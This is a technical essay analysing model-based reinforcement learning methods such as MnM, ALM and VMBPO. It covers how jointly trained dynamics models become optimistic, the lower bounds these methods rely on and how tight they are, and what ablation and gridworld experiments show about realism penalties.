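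Adding noise to the classifier's inputs is a better remedy than smoothing its labels. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) describes this proposal, which came from Sønderby and colleagues. The noise makes the real and generated distributions always overlap, so the log ratio stays finite. Suppose the real next state is a single point, the model's prediction lies a distance d away, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average penalty is then −50d², which is −0.5 at a distance of 0.1 and −12.5 at a distance of 0.5. Large errors are penalized much more than small ones, so training always pushes the prediction back towards the real next state. Noise can only shrink a KL divergence, however, so the penalty is still too small for a strict guarantee. Eysenbach and colleagues added noise of this size in their robotics experiments, but they also smoothed the labels,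 so the penalty was still capped at −2.2.

### A correct bound can prefer the worse policy

Even with a perfect classifier, the bound can favour the worse policy, as the lucky stream in the last section showed. This can also happen when rewards are not one-off, and the loss can be larger.

Suppose that in a deterministic world, one policy earns rewards that alternate between 1 and 9, averaging 5, and another earns 4 at every step. With γ = 0.99, their returns are 498 and 400. MnM averages the logarithms of the rewards, which amounts to comparing geometric means. The geometric mean of 1 and 9 is 3, so the objectives, converted back to returns, are about 298 for the alternating policy and 400 for the constant one. Both are valid lower bounds on the returns, but an agent that maximises them picks the worse policy.

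The bound can be loose because the logarithm gives low rewards too much weight, and the problem gets worse as rewards approach zero. Flattery isn't the cause, since the best model in a deterministic world is the true one. In one gridworld, Eysenbach and colleagues gave the agent 0.001 for an ordinary step and 10 at the goal. With γ near 1, a policy that alternated between those rewards would average 5 per step, but its bound would correspond to only 0.1.

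The tighter bound would rank the policies correctly, but nobody has an algorithm for it. ALM's shorter rollouts are a more practical answer because they loosen the bound less. With K = 3 and a perfect Q function, the alternating policy's bound rises from the equivalent of 2.98 per step to 4.89, while its real value is 4.98. The constant policy stays at 4, so the ranking is now correct. The long rollout causes the wrong ranking in this example, but it also makes a method depend on its model rather than its Q function.

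Adding a constant to every reward also works. With γ near 1, any constant above 3.5 restores the correct order. Adding 100, for example, makes the rewards 101 and 109 for one policy and 104 for the other, and the geometric mean of 101 and 109 is 104.9.

### The choice of zero sets the amount of flattery

MnM needs positive rewards, so many tasks require adding a constant to the reward. If episodes never end early, the constant doesn't change how policies rank by real return, but it changes how optimistic the best model is. The table shows the gamble and its safe alternative across a wider range of constants than before.

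| Constant added to every payoff | Best model's probability for the higher payoff | Excess in the plain forecast | Safe action's lead in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.989 | 4.40 | 0.103 |
| 0 | 0.909 | 3.68 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.521 | 0.19 | 0.0047 |
| 10,000 | 0.5002 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

The decision problem is the same in all four rows, and the objective correctly favours the safe action in each. But the flattery ranges from almost the maximum to almost none. A report that a joint method did or didn't produce an optimistic model therefore means little without the reward scale.

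Ghugare and colleagues treat this freedom as useful. They note that a[log(r + a) − log a] is close to r when the constant a is large. Maximising the logarithm of the shifted reward is therefore nearly the same as maximising the plain reward with a heavier realism penalty, and the constant a sets the penalty's weight. Performance dropped sharply when they applied the logarithm to ALM's original rewards, but when they first added 10,000 to each reward, ALM did as well as it had without the logarithm.

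This is a fair reply, and a larger constant does reduce flattery. But MnM then loses its advantage over VMBPO, because somebody has to tune the constant to the size of the rewards. For large a, the shifted objective is approximately VMBPO's, with a temperature of 1/a. A larger constant also makes the choice more sensitive to errors in the penalty. Adding 100 reduces the safe action's lead from 0.087 log units to 0.0047 (last column of the table), which makes the choice about 18 times as sensitive, so a classifier error of 0.005 in the gamble's favour is enough to reverse it.

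The argument also gives little support to ALM as Ghugare and colleagues usually ran it, with plain rewards and a weight of 0.1 on the classifier term. By their algebra, that weight corresponds to a = 0.001 when γ = 0.99. The approximation requires a to be much larger than the rewards, so it doesn't apply here.

### An earlier bound that holds only near the current policy

An older method avoids both the logarithm and the classifier. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, start from a bound in plain rewards:

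J_p(π) ≥ J_q(π) − D(q, π).

The discrepancy D must be at least as large as the model's over-prediction and zero when the model is exact, and the agent must be able to estimate it from real trajectories of a reference policy, usually the current one. Luo and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to find a D that works for every model and policy, so theirs is valid only for policies close to the reference. In each round, the algorithm searches for a model and a policy close to the reference that together maximise the right-hand side. It then collects new data and uses the new policy as the reference.

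This scheme guarantees, as MnM does not, that the real return never decreases from one round to the next. The proof has two steps. First, the new policy's real return is at least its bound. Second, that bound is at least the old policy's real return. The search could have chosen the old policy with the exact model, and the bound for that pair equals the old policy's real return because the exact model has zero discrepancy. The proof assumes that the network can represent the exact model and that the search finds the true maximum. The second step fails for MnM, because its bound can be loose even for an exact model. An agent that moved from the alternating rewards to the constant 4 would raise MnM's objective while its return fell.

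The exact model therefore always maximises this bound for a given policy near the reference. A flattering model can match the exact model's value but not exceed it, because each unit of over-prediction adds at least one unit of discrepancy. MnM's bound, however, can be higher for a flattering model than for the exact one.

This protection has gaps in practice. Luo and colleagues work out their simplest discrepancy, the average distance between the predicted and the real next state, for deterministic worlds. Eysenbach and colleagues object that when outcomes involve chance, even the best model has a discrepancy above zero. Suppose a deterministic model predicts a single payoff m for the gamble, and the discrepancy is the average distance between m and the real payoff. For any m between 1 and 10 this distance is 4.5, so the bound is m − 4.5. Predicting the correct average, 5.5, gives a bound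 of 1, while the most flattering prediction, 10, gives 5.5. The bound still holds and still ranks the gamble below the safe 6, but joint training would push the model's prediction up to 10.

The guarantee can also be very loose, even for policies close to the reference policy. One version of the discrepancy includes the term 2κ²δB, where κ = γ/(1 − γ), δ is the permitted distance from the reference policy, and B limits the size of the states. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and B = 1, this term is about 196, which exceeds the maximum possible return of 100 when rewards are at most 1. Luo and colleagues say such factors are unavoidable in the worst case but probably too pessimistic for real tasks. They found the model accurate enough around the current policy to drop the distance constraint.

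They also dropped joint training from their practical algorithm, Stochastic Lower Bound Optimization (SLBO), which stops the gradient of the predicted return before it reaches the model. They report that training the model to raise its own predicted return could make the optimisation unstable and generally did not improve performance. SLBO's good results on simulated robots are therefore evidence for fitting the model to data, not for joint training. Mete and colleagues have since used joint training, with a loss that trains the model in the same way as the policy.

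A shared bound doesn't have to reward the model for predicting high returns. *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning* (2022) starts from the same kind of inequality, for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It trains the model only to shrink the gap between predicted and real return, which becomes a weighted KL fit to the data. The weights focus the model's accuracy where the policy needs it, and only the policy is trained to raise the predicted return.

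### A bound on return does not cover a crash

All these bounds concern only the expected return. A bound can hold even when the model is badly wrong about other things people want to know, such as how often a robot will crash.

Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of crashing. The return is 1 if it crashes and 10 if it doesn't, so the true average is 9.1. MnM's best model weights each outcome by its return, which gives a crash a probability of (0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10), or 1.1%. The objective equals log 9.1 exactly, so it gives the correct average return. But an engineer who requires a crash rate below 5% and checks it by counting crashes in the model would approve this policy, which crashes twice as often as the limit allows.

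The problem gets worse as the crash becomes more serious, because the model then simulates it more rarely. If the return after a crash is 0.1 instead of 1, crashes occur in only 0.11% of the model's runs, even though the bound correctly accounts for the lower return.

In principle, the classifier can be used to correct the crash rate. It estimates p/q for a crash at 9.1, and 9.1 times 1.1% gives the true 10%. This works well for one step, but over a long trajectory the correction is a product of many such ratios, and their errors multiply. An error of 0.05 in the log ratio at each of 100 steps again distorts the answer by a factor of 148. A simpler solution is to fit a second model to the same data by maximum likelihood and read the crash rate from that.

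Eysenbach and colleagues defend reusing an optimistic model with a small test. They took the model that MnM had learned for one goal in a gridworld with random moves and used it to train agents for three other goals. For two of these goals, agents learned about equally well in the optimistic model and in the true dynamics. For the third and hardest, only the agent trained in the optimistic model learned to reach the goal. So optimism about one goal need not hurt progress towards another. But the test didn't measure whether the model's probabilities were right, and a safety limit depends on those probabilities.

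Control theorists who plan with optimistic dynamics prove safety separately from reward. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), one lemma bounds how far the optimistic dynamics can deviate from the true ones, a second shows that the resulting policy is safe, and a third covers its reward. MnM's theorem corresponds only to the lemma about reward.

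## Experiments in small worlds where everything can be computed

When a world is small enough to list in a table, researchers can calculate the realism penalty exactly and study MnM's optimistic model without any classifier error. Eysenbach and colleagues ran several such tests. Most use gridworlds, where the agent moves up, down, left or right from the top-left square towards a goal. In some of them the agent can slip, meaning that a random move replaces the one it chose. The appendix of Eysenbach and colleagues gives these settings:

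| Experiment | Grid | Slips | Rewards | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | 10 × 10 | 50% of moves | 0.001 per step, 10 at the goal | 0.9 |
| Learning speed, second listing | 10 × 10 | 90% of moves | 0.001 for moving away from the goal, 1.001 for staying at the same distance, 2.001 for moving closer | 0.5 |
| Bound check | 10 × 10 | apparently 50% | 1 per step, 10 at the goal | apparently 0.9 |
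| Blurred model | 15 × 15 | none | 1 per step, 100 at the goal | 0.9 |

The first two rows conflict because the appendix lists both for the same figure. The first row probably applies to the learning curves and the second to the picture of the learned model beside them. The worked examples below are new, with numbers calculated from these settings and the published formulas.

### Slips that lead to the goal

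In the real gridworld a slip is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, but in MnM's model slips tend to go towards the goal. The main text describes this model as trained against a classifier, but according to the appendix, the researchers calculated it for the learning-speed test by combining the true dynamics with the agent's current value estimates. The tilt towards the goal in this test therefore comes from the formula for the best model. The experiment can add only evidence about how an agent fares when it learns inside such a model.

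To gauge the size of the tilt, suppose that only the next move can slip, no walls are near, and the agent then walks straight to the goal and stays there. When the agent is five squares from the goal and tries to move closer, it succeeds 75% of the time, but the best model predicts 89%. At ten squares the model predicts 85%, because discounting shrinks the difference between a good slip and a bad one when the goal is further away. In plain rewards, the tilt at five squares raises the expected return from the next square onwards from 62.5 to 64.3, an increase of about 3% from one possible slip.

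The second listing would give a much stronger tilt because its reward depends on the move itself, and a move towards the goal earns 2,001 times as much as a move away. If the model's objective includes that reward, the model turns a real 55% chance of getting closer into 98%. So the published picture may show far more flattery than the agent in the learning curves encountered.

### Two explanations for the faster learning

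The learning-speed test compared MnM with VMBPO and with Q-learning on a perfect model. Q-learning keeps a table of Q values and, after each transition, moves one entry a small step towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. All the agents got the same amount of data and number of updates, and took a random action half the time while exploring. They were scored in the real dynamics. MnM solved the task fastest, even though Q-learning had a perfect model.

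Eysenbach and colleagues attribute this to optimism. An agent whose slips tend to carry it to the goal finds the reward sooner, so it has something to learn from. That is plausible, but MnM also takes the logarithm of the rewards. An ablation (a run with one part removed) suggests that this matters a great deal, since performance in this gridworld was poor without the logarithm. No run combined logarithmic rewards with the true dynamics, so the comparison can't separate the effect of optimism from that of the logarithm.

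The logarithm could speed up learning for a reason unrelated to the model. Suppose the table of Q values starts at zero, as is common. With plain rewards, an action the agent has tried earns 0.001 and looks slightly better than an untried one, so the agent tends to repeat itself. With logarithms, an ordinary step earns about −0.46 before the realism penalty, so tried actions look worse than untried ones and the agent explores the maze systematically.

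The same suspicion applies to VMBPO's poor result. VMBPO has the realism penalty but no logarithm, so the ablation and the VMBPO run are nearly the same experiment. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that VMBPO did badly because its objective favours risk, but the agent has few risky options to choose from in this gridworld, since half the moves are random whatever it chooses.

A more likely cause is that the choice of action matters so little in VMBPO's model. In the one-slip example at five squares, choosing to move towards the goal instead of away from it raises the real return by 5.6. It raises VMBPO's objective by only 1.1 when the temperature η is 1, as in these runs. The model makes a lucky slip nearly certain after either action, so the two actions differ only in the small penalty for that luck.

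### Reusing the model for other goals

The transfer test described earlier isolates the model's effect better, because Eysenbach and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning in both the true and the optimistic dynamics, over five random seeds. Q-learning solved task C, the hardest of the three new tasks, only in the optimistic dynamics. This is the best evidence from the small worlds that the tilt itself can help an agent explore.

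The test gives less evidence on whether optimism can do harm. Tasks B and C resemble the original task because the agent again has to get around the wall. Slips biased towards the old goal therefore push it roughly the right way. Only task A is dissimilar, and Eysenbach and colleagues describe it as much easier. Their conclusion that the bias doesn't seem to slow learning on dissimilar tasks therefore rests on a single easy goal. A harder test would start the agent near the old goal and send it back across the maze, so that the model's slips would push it the wrong way in imagination.

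### Checking the bound

The bound check used value iteration, which recalculates every square's value from known transition probabilities until the values settle. Sampling and neural network errors therefore don't affect the earlier result that MnM's bound holds and VMBPO's objective overestimates the return.

The theorem covers every model and policy, so a violation by MnM would have pointed to a mistake in the proof or the code. The check found none, which is some evidence that both are correct. But the world had only 100 squares and four actions, so the researchers could look up the true probability of every transition. A robot's classifier has to estimate that probability for transitions nobody has recorded, and the check doesn't test how accurate those estimates are.

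The main text presents the plotted quantity as the simple bound, but according to the appendix, the researchers estimated the tighter bound, which uses a learned discount. The conclusion holds in either case. The tighter bound equals the simple one when the discount keeps its usual values, so the best learned discount can't give a lower bound than the simple one. If the tighter bound stays below the return, the simple bound does too.

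The change of rewards matters more for how tight the bound looks. For this check, an ordinary step gave a reward of 1 instead of 0.001. With the new rewards, an agent that never slips and walks ten steps to the goal has a return of 41.4, and the simple bound, converted back to a return, is 22.3. With the original rewards, the return is 34.9 and the bound is only 0.25, about 140 times too low. Both bounds are valid, but the second is almost useless for judging how well the policy performs.

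### Updates that diverged

Eysenbach and colleagues found that the value-iteration version of MnM diverged unless they averaged the updates by replacing the policy and the model in each round with an equal mix of the old and new versions.

In theory this shouldn't be necessary. Chow and colleagues proved that VMBPO's exact updates converge, because each round brings any two sets of value estimates closer together. The same argument works for MnM's simple bound, where each round shrinks the differences between estimates by at least the factor γ, provided every round uses the best model for the current values and applies the full penalty for it.

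So the procedure must have departed from that ideal somewhere, but Eysenbach and colleagues don't say where. The cause could be the learned discount, the blurred model, or a penalty that lags behind the model. If the penalty still refers to the previous round's model, a transition which that model made too rare carries a bonus just as the new model starts to make it common. The bonus raises the values, and the next model shifts further towards them. Averaging would reduce this mismatch by keeping successive models close together.

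A lag of this kind would be hard to avoid with neural networks, because the classifier always learns from transitions that a slightly older model produced. The proof of the bound shows that the objective is below the return at every moment, but it doesn't establish whether the updates converge.

### A bet against the wind

The test for risk-seeking uses only three states. The agent can go left or right. The right-hand state gives slightly more reward, but wind blows the agent out of it half the time, so going left yields more reward overall. MnM learned to go left, while VMBPO went right and received less reward.

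An example with made-up rewards shows how this happens. Suppose the reward per step is 1 in the middle state, 6 on the left and 7 on the right, with γ = 0.9, and the wind blows the agent back to the middle. An agent that keeps returning to the right spends a third of its time in the middle and averages 5 per step in the long run, compared with 6 on the left. But a model that removes the wind completely incurs a realism penalty of only log 2, or 0.69, per step. At η = 1, VMBPO subtracts this penalty from the reward, so the right appears to be worth about 6.3 per step, more than the 6 on the left.

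In this example, VMBPO's best model for an agent that goes right cuts the chance of being blown away from 50% to less than 1%. MnM's best model only cuts it to 47%, because MnM's objective compresses the rewards with a logarithm and shrinks them by another factor of ten with the factor 1 − γ, while the penalty stays the same size. MnM's model is still slightly too optimistic about the policy, but removing the wind would increase the penalty far more than the reward term.

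The result depends on the temperature. At η = 0.5 the penalty weighs twice as much, and VMBPO would go left in this example. Eysenbach and colleagues used η = 1 in the gridworlds and list no settings for the three-state world. Their experiment shows that VMBPO can choose the worse option, as the theory predicts, but tuning the temperature might have prevented this.

### A wall that the model can't see

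In the remaining experiment, the model is wrong for a different reason. The 15 × 15 maze has no slips, but the researchers averaged the effects of each action over each 3 × 3 block of squares, so the model had to make the same predictions for every square in a block. This imitates a network too small to represent the details.

Suppose a wall runs along the right-hand side of a block. Moving right fails in three of the nine squares and works in the other six, so the blurred model gives it a two-thirds chance of success everywhere in the block, including the three squares against the wall. An agent planning in this model expects to get through the wall after one and a half attempts on average.

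Without the realism penalty, the agent tried to walk through the wall and never reached the goal. With the penalty, it avoided the obstacles and solved the maze. The false openings came from the averaging and would have appeared without any reward gradient, so this is model exploitation, not flattery. The experiment is still relevant because the penalty applies to unrealistic transitions whatever their cause.

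In the main text, Eysenbach and colleagues report limiting the capacity of both the classifier and the model, but in the appendix they report calculating the classifier from the true and blurred dynamics. They needed label smoothing of 0.7 in this run because the penalties were otherwise infinite. Smoothing that strong penalizes impossible moves too lightly for the guarantee to apply, so the experiment shows that a weakened penalty can still be useful but does not test the bound.

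The exact penalty would have had its own problem. Eysenbach and colleagues expect the best policy to avoid squares with infinite penalties, but it can do that and still reach the goal only if some route is free of them. If every route crosses a block where the model allows an impossible move that the agent might attempt, the bound for reaching the goal is minus infinity. This is still a valid lower bound, but an agent that maximised it would stay in a clear corner and collect 1 per step.

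When Eysenbach and colleagues removed the penalty in the 10 × 10 gridworld but kept the logarithm, performance hardly changed and may even have improved slightly. This seems to contradict the wall experiment, but they warn against reading too much into the ablation and point to the maze with the wall, where the penalty was essential.

The gridworld model exaggerates the chance of lucky slips but gives no probability to impossible moves, and it makes every route look somewhat better than it is. In the one-slip example, the average penalty is 0.07 for trying to move towards the goal and 0.13 for trying to move away, so moving towards the goal is the better choice with or without these penalties. In the blurred maze, the model's errors favour one route over another. Only the penalty distinguishes the false opening in the wall from a real one, and without it the agent picks the wrong route.

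## Neural-network experiments that remove one safeguard at a time

In the blurred maze, the realism penalty kept the agent from trying to walk through a wall. But when Eysenbach and colleagues turned to simulated robots in 2021, they removed the penalty from the policy's reward because the robots learned better without it. The resulting method, MnM-approx, has no guarantee. ALM also lost its guarantee in the version that Ghugare and colleagues ran in 2022. Both methods still worked, so something other than a guarantee must have kept their models usable.

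### A policy without the realism penalty

Eysenbach and colleagues noticed the problem in a task where a robot arm is rewarded only for opening a drawer. Adding the classifier term to the policy's reward made the arm learn much worse. They attribute this to the term discouraging exploration. Some methods give an agent a bonus for reaching places that its model predicts badly, because new data is most useful there, but the classifier term penalizes the agent for reaching them. An arm that has never touched the drawer has a poor model of it, so the penalty is largest there.

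MnM-approx therefore trains its policy on the plain task reward, without the logarithm. The classifier remains only in the model's loss, which adds the classifier's log ratio to the value of the predicted next state.

This also changes which model is best, because the values are now sums of plain rewards. The best model is proportional to p · exp(V), which is VMBPO's rule at a temperature of 1. In the gamble, this rule gives the 10 a probability of 0.9999. VMBPO subtracts a penalty for inflating that probability and values the gamble at 9.31. MnM-approx subtracts nothing from the policy's reward, so it forecasts 9.999 for a gamble worth 5.5. It would choose the gamble over a sure 9.9, while VMBPO would take the 9.9.

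Because the robot tasks are deterministic, an exact classifier would prevent all of this by giving invented outcomes an infinite penalty. A trained classifier can't do that, so the other safeguards matter.

### What still limits the model in MnM-approx

The classifier is the only part of MnM-approx that directly opposes the value term. Eysenbach and colleagues found that it needed to be large for stable learning, with 1,024 units in each of two layers. Drawing its fake examples from both the current model and a slow-moving copy of that model made training somewhat more stable. The copy's older examples may help prevent the cycling that Salimans and colleagues described, where a generator returns to mistakes that the classifier no longer rejects. Two standard remedies for unstable GANs, gradient penalties and spectral normalisation, made performance worse.

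Another safeguard is to delay adding the value term to the model's loss. The robot first collects 10,000 transitions with random actions. The model and classifier then train for 100,000 batches before the policy starts to learn, and the value term enters the loss after another 100,000. Without this delay, the model would learn to favour states that an untrained value network happened to rate highly. But MnM-approx makes 20 or 40 updates per real step, so the delay restrains the model for only the first 2,500 to 5,000 real steps of policy training.

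The value term also uses the smaller of two value estimates. Suppose a false next state has a true value of 8 and the two networks estimate it at 12 and 7. The value term uses 7, so the model gains nothing by predicting this state. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the smaller estimate is too low by 0.56σ on average. Using the smaller estimate works against accidental errors but does much less against flattery, because both value networks learn from transitions generated by the same model. If the model is too optimistic, both estimates will be too high.

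Finally, MnM-approx rolls the model forward only one step at a time, always starting from a state the robot actually visited. This keeps the model's inputs close to the data, and the classifier scores transitions that start from the same kind of state it was trained on. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried longer rollouts on the drawer task, performance fell steadily as the rollouts got longer.

One-step rollouts keep the model near familiar states, but they don't stop optimism from accumulating. The value function learns from the model's transitions, and each update adds the estimated value of the predicted state to the current reward, so small exaggerations carry over into later estimates. Suppose every predicted next state is worth 0.05 more than the real one. The error e in the value function then settles where e = γ(0.05 + e), which gives about 5 at a discount factor of γ = 0.99. An endless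 rollout would produce the same error.

### A puck that moves by itself

The clearest signs of flattery in MnM-approx come from two pictures of its learned dynamics. In Pusher, where a robot arm has to push a puck, the model predicts that the puck will slide towards the gripper before anything touches it. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the model makes the robot more likely to stay upright after it trips. Eysenbach and colleagues call the puck's motion physically unrealistic and suggest that both errors may make the tasks easier to learn.

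Neither should happen according to the theory, because the best model of a deterministic world is the true one. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to neural networks' limited capacity. A network that can't represent the exact dynamics treats the next state as uncertain, and the value term then favours the better possibilities.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't require a limited network, is the noise in the classifier's inputs. With noise of 0.1, the average penalty for misplacing a predicted state by a distance d is 50d², as calculated earlier. If the state's value rises by k per unit of distance, the net gain is kd − 50d², which is largest at d = k/100. With k = 10, the model shifts its prediction by 0.1 and raises the forecast value by 1. Even with an ideal classifier, the model would make small, physically impossible shifts towards higher value. The label smoothing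 would allow larger ones.

This explanation is testable because the shift is proportional to the square of the noise. Halving the noise should cut the puck's unexplained motion to a quarter, if nothing else changes. Eysenbach and colleagues mention that automatic tuning of the noise reduced performance, but they report no measurements of its effect on the predictions.

The pictures also lack a comparison with a likelihood-trained model on the same data. Such a model makes mistakes around contact too, since it has to learn exactly where the gripper ends and the puck begins. Similarly, if the cheetah data contains mostly successful recoveries, a model could become optimistic without any reward gradient. The direction of the puck's motion makes flattery the more likely explanation, because blurring the moment of contact would make the puck move too early, usually away from the arm. But two examples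 can't show how large or common the bias is.

### Steadier values than the likelihood baseline

If training a model for reward led to severe flattery, MnM-approx should predict higher values than MBPO, whose model learns from likelihood alone. Eysenbach and colleagues found the opposite on the drawer task, where MBPO's Q values became very large while those of MnM-approx were steadier and, in their judgement, more accurate. On other tasks, MBPO's values tended to peak early and then fall, which suggests that the early values were too high.

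Wei and colleagues list this result under MnM and take it as a sign that the method resists model exploitation. But the run used MnM-approx, so the proved bound can't explain the result.

The result shows that any flattery in MnM-approx was smaller than the errors that inflated MBPO's values, but it doesn't rule flattery out. MnM-approx replaces MBPO's likelihood loss with a classifier and also adds the value term. If the classifier removed 10 units of accidental over-prediction and the value term added 3 units of flattery, the total would still fall by 7. Separating the two effects would require a run with the classifier loss but without the value term, and Eysenbach and colleagues report no such run on the robots.

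They also chose the drawer task for this analysis because the two methods' performance differed noticeably on it. That makes it a sensible place to look for an explanation, but a poor basis for estimating how large the effect usually is.

The model's prediction errors looked fairly ordinary. Eysenbach and colleagues tracked its mean squared error on held-out transitions, using the best error of a likelihood-trained model as the baseline. On one task with a robotic claw, all three runs came close to the baseline but didn't quite reach it. On the drawer task, three of five runs ended with errors well below the baseline, and the other two seem to have failed to converge.

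Mean squared error detects flattery poorly because it counts errors in every direction equally. Suppose a model's squared error is 0.10 and the value term shifts every prediction by 0.05 towards higher value. If the other errors have no preferred direction, the squared error rises by 0.05², to 0.1025, which would be hard to notice on a plot. If value rises by 10 per unit of distance, the same shift adds 0.5 to the value of every predicted state. At γ = 0.99, this accumulates to an over-prediction of about 50 in the value function.

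For the same reason, the two failed runs are hard to interpret. Their models may have flattered the policy so strongly that the predictions became useless, or the classifier and model may have become unstable, as GANs often do. The errors would distinguish these cases, because flattery would make the predicted states more valuable than the recorded ones on average, while ordinary instability would not consistently raise or lower their value. Model advantage, which Wei and colleagues describe, measures this difference in value.

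In benchmark scores, MnM-approx roughly matched MBPO at locomotion and beat it on manipulation tasks with complicated contacts.

### How ALM ties its forecasts to real rewards

ALM also trains its model for reward, but it learns the values themselves from real experience. Its encoder compresses each observation into 50 numbers. To train the model, ALM unrolls it in latent space over a recorded three-step sequence, using the actions the robot took. The loss trains the encoder and the latent model to produce high predicted rewards along the way and a high Q value at the end. It also includes a KL penalty for differences between the predicted representation and the encoder's representation of the observation that actually followed.

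The KL term is of the form D(q‖p), the natural penalty for wishful predictions.

The networks that predict rewards and Q values train for accuracy, and only on real transitions, which creates a second check on flattery. Suppose a state earns 5, and the encoder changes its representation so that the reward network outputs 6. The next update trains the reward network to predict the recorded reward of 5 from the new representation, so its output falls back towards 5. The encoder can gain this way only until the reward network adjusts.

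This check covers only representations that the encoder produces from real observations. The latent model could predict a representation that corresponds to no real observation, where the reward network has no data and has to extrapolate. The KL term guards against this by keeping the predictions close to the encoder's outputs. ALM therefore needs both the KL term and the recorded rewards, which tie the encoder's outputs to what really happened.

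Using real data for the Q function also keeps the model's optimism, like the classifier errors discussed earlier, from adding up over more than three imagined steps.

### What happened when parts of ALM were missing

Ghugare and colleagues removed three parts of ALM one at a time and compared the returns. Removing the KL term did by far the most damage. Removing the classifier from the policy's reward made learning less stable, especially for the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker. Removing the value term from the encoder's loss changed little.

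They also had the latent model predict a well-trained HalfCheetah's trajectory step by step, starting from the first observation. The full model's predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps. Without the KL term, the predictions diverged after two steps, and the encoder gave different states the same representation.

The table sets these results beside the other safeguards that both methods use or leave out.

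| Safeguard | MnM-approx | ALM | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-consistency term in the model's loss | classifier | KL term | ALM without it: representations collapse and returns drop |
| Realism penalty in the policy's reward | none | weight of 0.1 | MnM with it: lower returns; ALM without it: less stable learning |
| Data for the value function | model transitions | real transitions | ALM with model transitions: not much benefit |
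| Imagined steps | 1 | 3 | MnM-approx with more: lower returns; ALM: 3 worked best |
| Slow-moving copy of a network | dynamics model | encoder | ALM with it: less variable returns |

The small effect of the value term is the most surprising result, since this term is the main source of pressure towards flattery. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that the term may be redundant because it is meant to encourage exploration through optimism, and Q functions already tend to overestimate values. The researchers list its lack of benefit as a limitation and propose looking for tasks where an optimistic representation helps.

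The ablation doesn't remove all of the pressure to flatter the policy. As Ghugare and colleagues describe it, the value term is separate from the predicted rewards of the three imagined steps, which remain in the loss. The ablation also compares returns rather than forecasts, so it could miss a model becoming less flattering if the same actions still looked best.

In another experiment, Ghugare and colleagues took the logarithm of the rewards only when training the encoder and latent model, and left the policy's rewards plain. At a reward of 5, the logarithm's slope is one fifth of the plain reward's, so this considerably weakens the pressure on the model to make high forecasts. Performance didn't change, which again suggests that returns depend little on that pressure.

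One comparison seems to contradict this. Ghugare and colleagues also tried a version of ALM whose encoder and latent model learned by maximum likelihood, and it earned lower returns than the original. They conclude that a shared objective helps. But this version had to reconstruct the full observation, while ALM only has to predict its own compact representation. The difference in returns may come entirely from what the model has to predict rather than from the reward gradient.

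### Whether the collapse was flattery

The run without the KL term is the closest of any to a test of what a pure reward gradient does to a model. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) gives ALM's encoder loss for one step, which consists of the predicted reward, the predicted value and the KL term. Without the KL term, the encoder and latent model are trained only to raise the predicted reward and value.

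Flattery could cause the collapse directly. If one representation has the highest predicted value, moving another state's representation towards it lowers the loss, so the encoder would eventually represent all states like the best one.

But a collapsed encoder doesn't necessarily over-predict. Suppose two states earn 10 and 1, occur equally often and share one representation. The reward network can't distinguish them, so it learns to predict 5.5 for both, which is correct on average. The second check still works after the collapse, even though the representation is useless for choosing actions.

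A collapse does not require a reward gradient either. In 20 small maze-like tasks with sparse rewards, Ni and colleagues measured the rank of their agents' representations, roughly the number of independent directions the encoder uses. One agent trained its encoder only to make its value estimates accurate, and the rank fell during training, although nothing in the loss pushed the encoder towards higher values. When the reward is almost always zero, the encoder barely needs to distinguish between states for the value estimates to be accurate.

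Ni and colleagues reached the same result a different way in simulated robots. They trained an encoder to predict its own next representation, as ALM does, and varied whether the prediction target could change to make the task easier. When the target can change, an encoder can reduce its error by giving every state a similar representation. The rank of the representations fell from its initial 50, and the returns fell with it. The damage was much smaller when they stopped the gradient through the target or used a slow-moving copy of the encoder. They also proved that stopping the gradient prevents this collapse in a simplified linear model trained without reward.

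*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) similarly warns that its initial joint loss can lead to degenerate solutions, particularly when rewards are sparse or the data covers few states. This can happen even though the loss penalises only errors in predicted rewards and representations and has no term that favours high rewards. The remedy is again a slow-moving copy that supplies the targets.

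The collapse in ALM is therefore weak evidence of flattery. The latent model's failed predictions are more interesting, because they diverged after two steps even though predicting the next representation should be easy if every state has the same one. Without the KL term, nothing in the loss compares those predictions with the encoder's outputs, so training can push them wherever the reward and value networks output high values, including places where those networks have no data. That would be flattery in the latent model, even if the encoder's own forecasts were right on average.

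To test whether the model over-predicts, one could pass the diverging predictions through the reward and Q networks and compare the resulting forecast with the return that the same actions really earned. The model is over-predicting if the forecast rises above the real return as the predictions diverge. A second run could remove the KL term, the predicted rewards and the value term, leaving the encoder and latent model at their random initial weights. Any over-prediction that remained could not come from the reward gradient. If the encoder still gave different states different representations in this run, that would also show that the reward gradient caused the collapse.

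### When a penalty in the policy's reward helps

MnM learned worse with the realism penalty in the policy's reward, while ALM learned more steadily with it, which may be because ALM's penalty is much smaller. If the penalty averages 1 per step, MnM's full weight over an infinite horizon with γ = 0.99 lowers the return by 100, which can easily outweigh the reward for opening a drawer. ALM applies the penalty for three steps at a weight of 0.1, which lowers the return by only 0.3. A penalty this small can affect how the agent chooses between actions of similar value without keeping it away from everything it hasn't learned yet. Ghugare and colleagues found that ALM worked across a range of weights, but returns rose more slowly on some tasks when the weight was higher.

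Randomness in the environment also matters. Wei and colleagues' method, DAM, trains its model by likelihood, weighting each recorded trajectory by its return. This leads to the same optimistic distribution as MnM's ideal model, in which the gamble's 10 has a probability of 0.909. DAM then corrects for the optimism when it trains the policy, by multiplying imagined rewards by the ratio p/q. In the gamble, this multiplies the 10 by 0.55 and the 1 by 5.5, so the average is the true 5.5. Wei and colleagues tested DAM in driving simulations where the same action could lead to quite different outcomes, and it performed well only with this correction.

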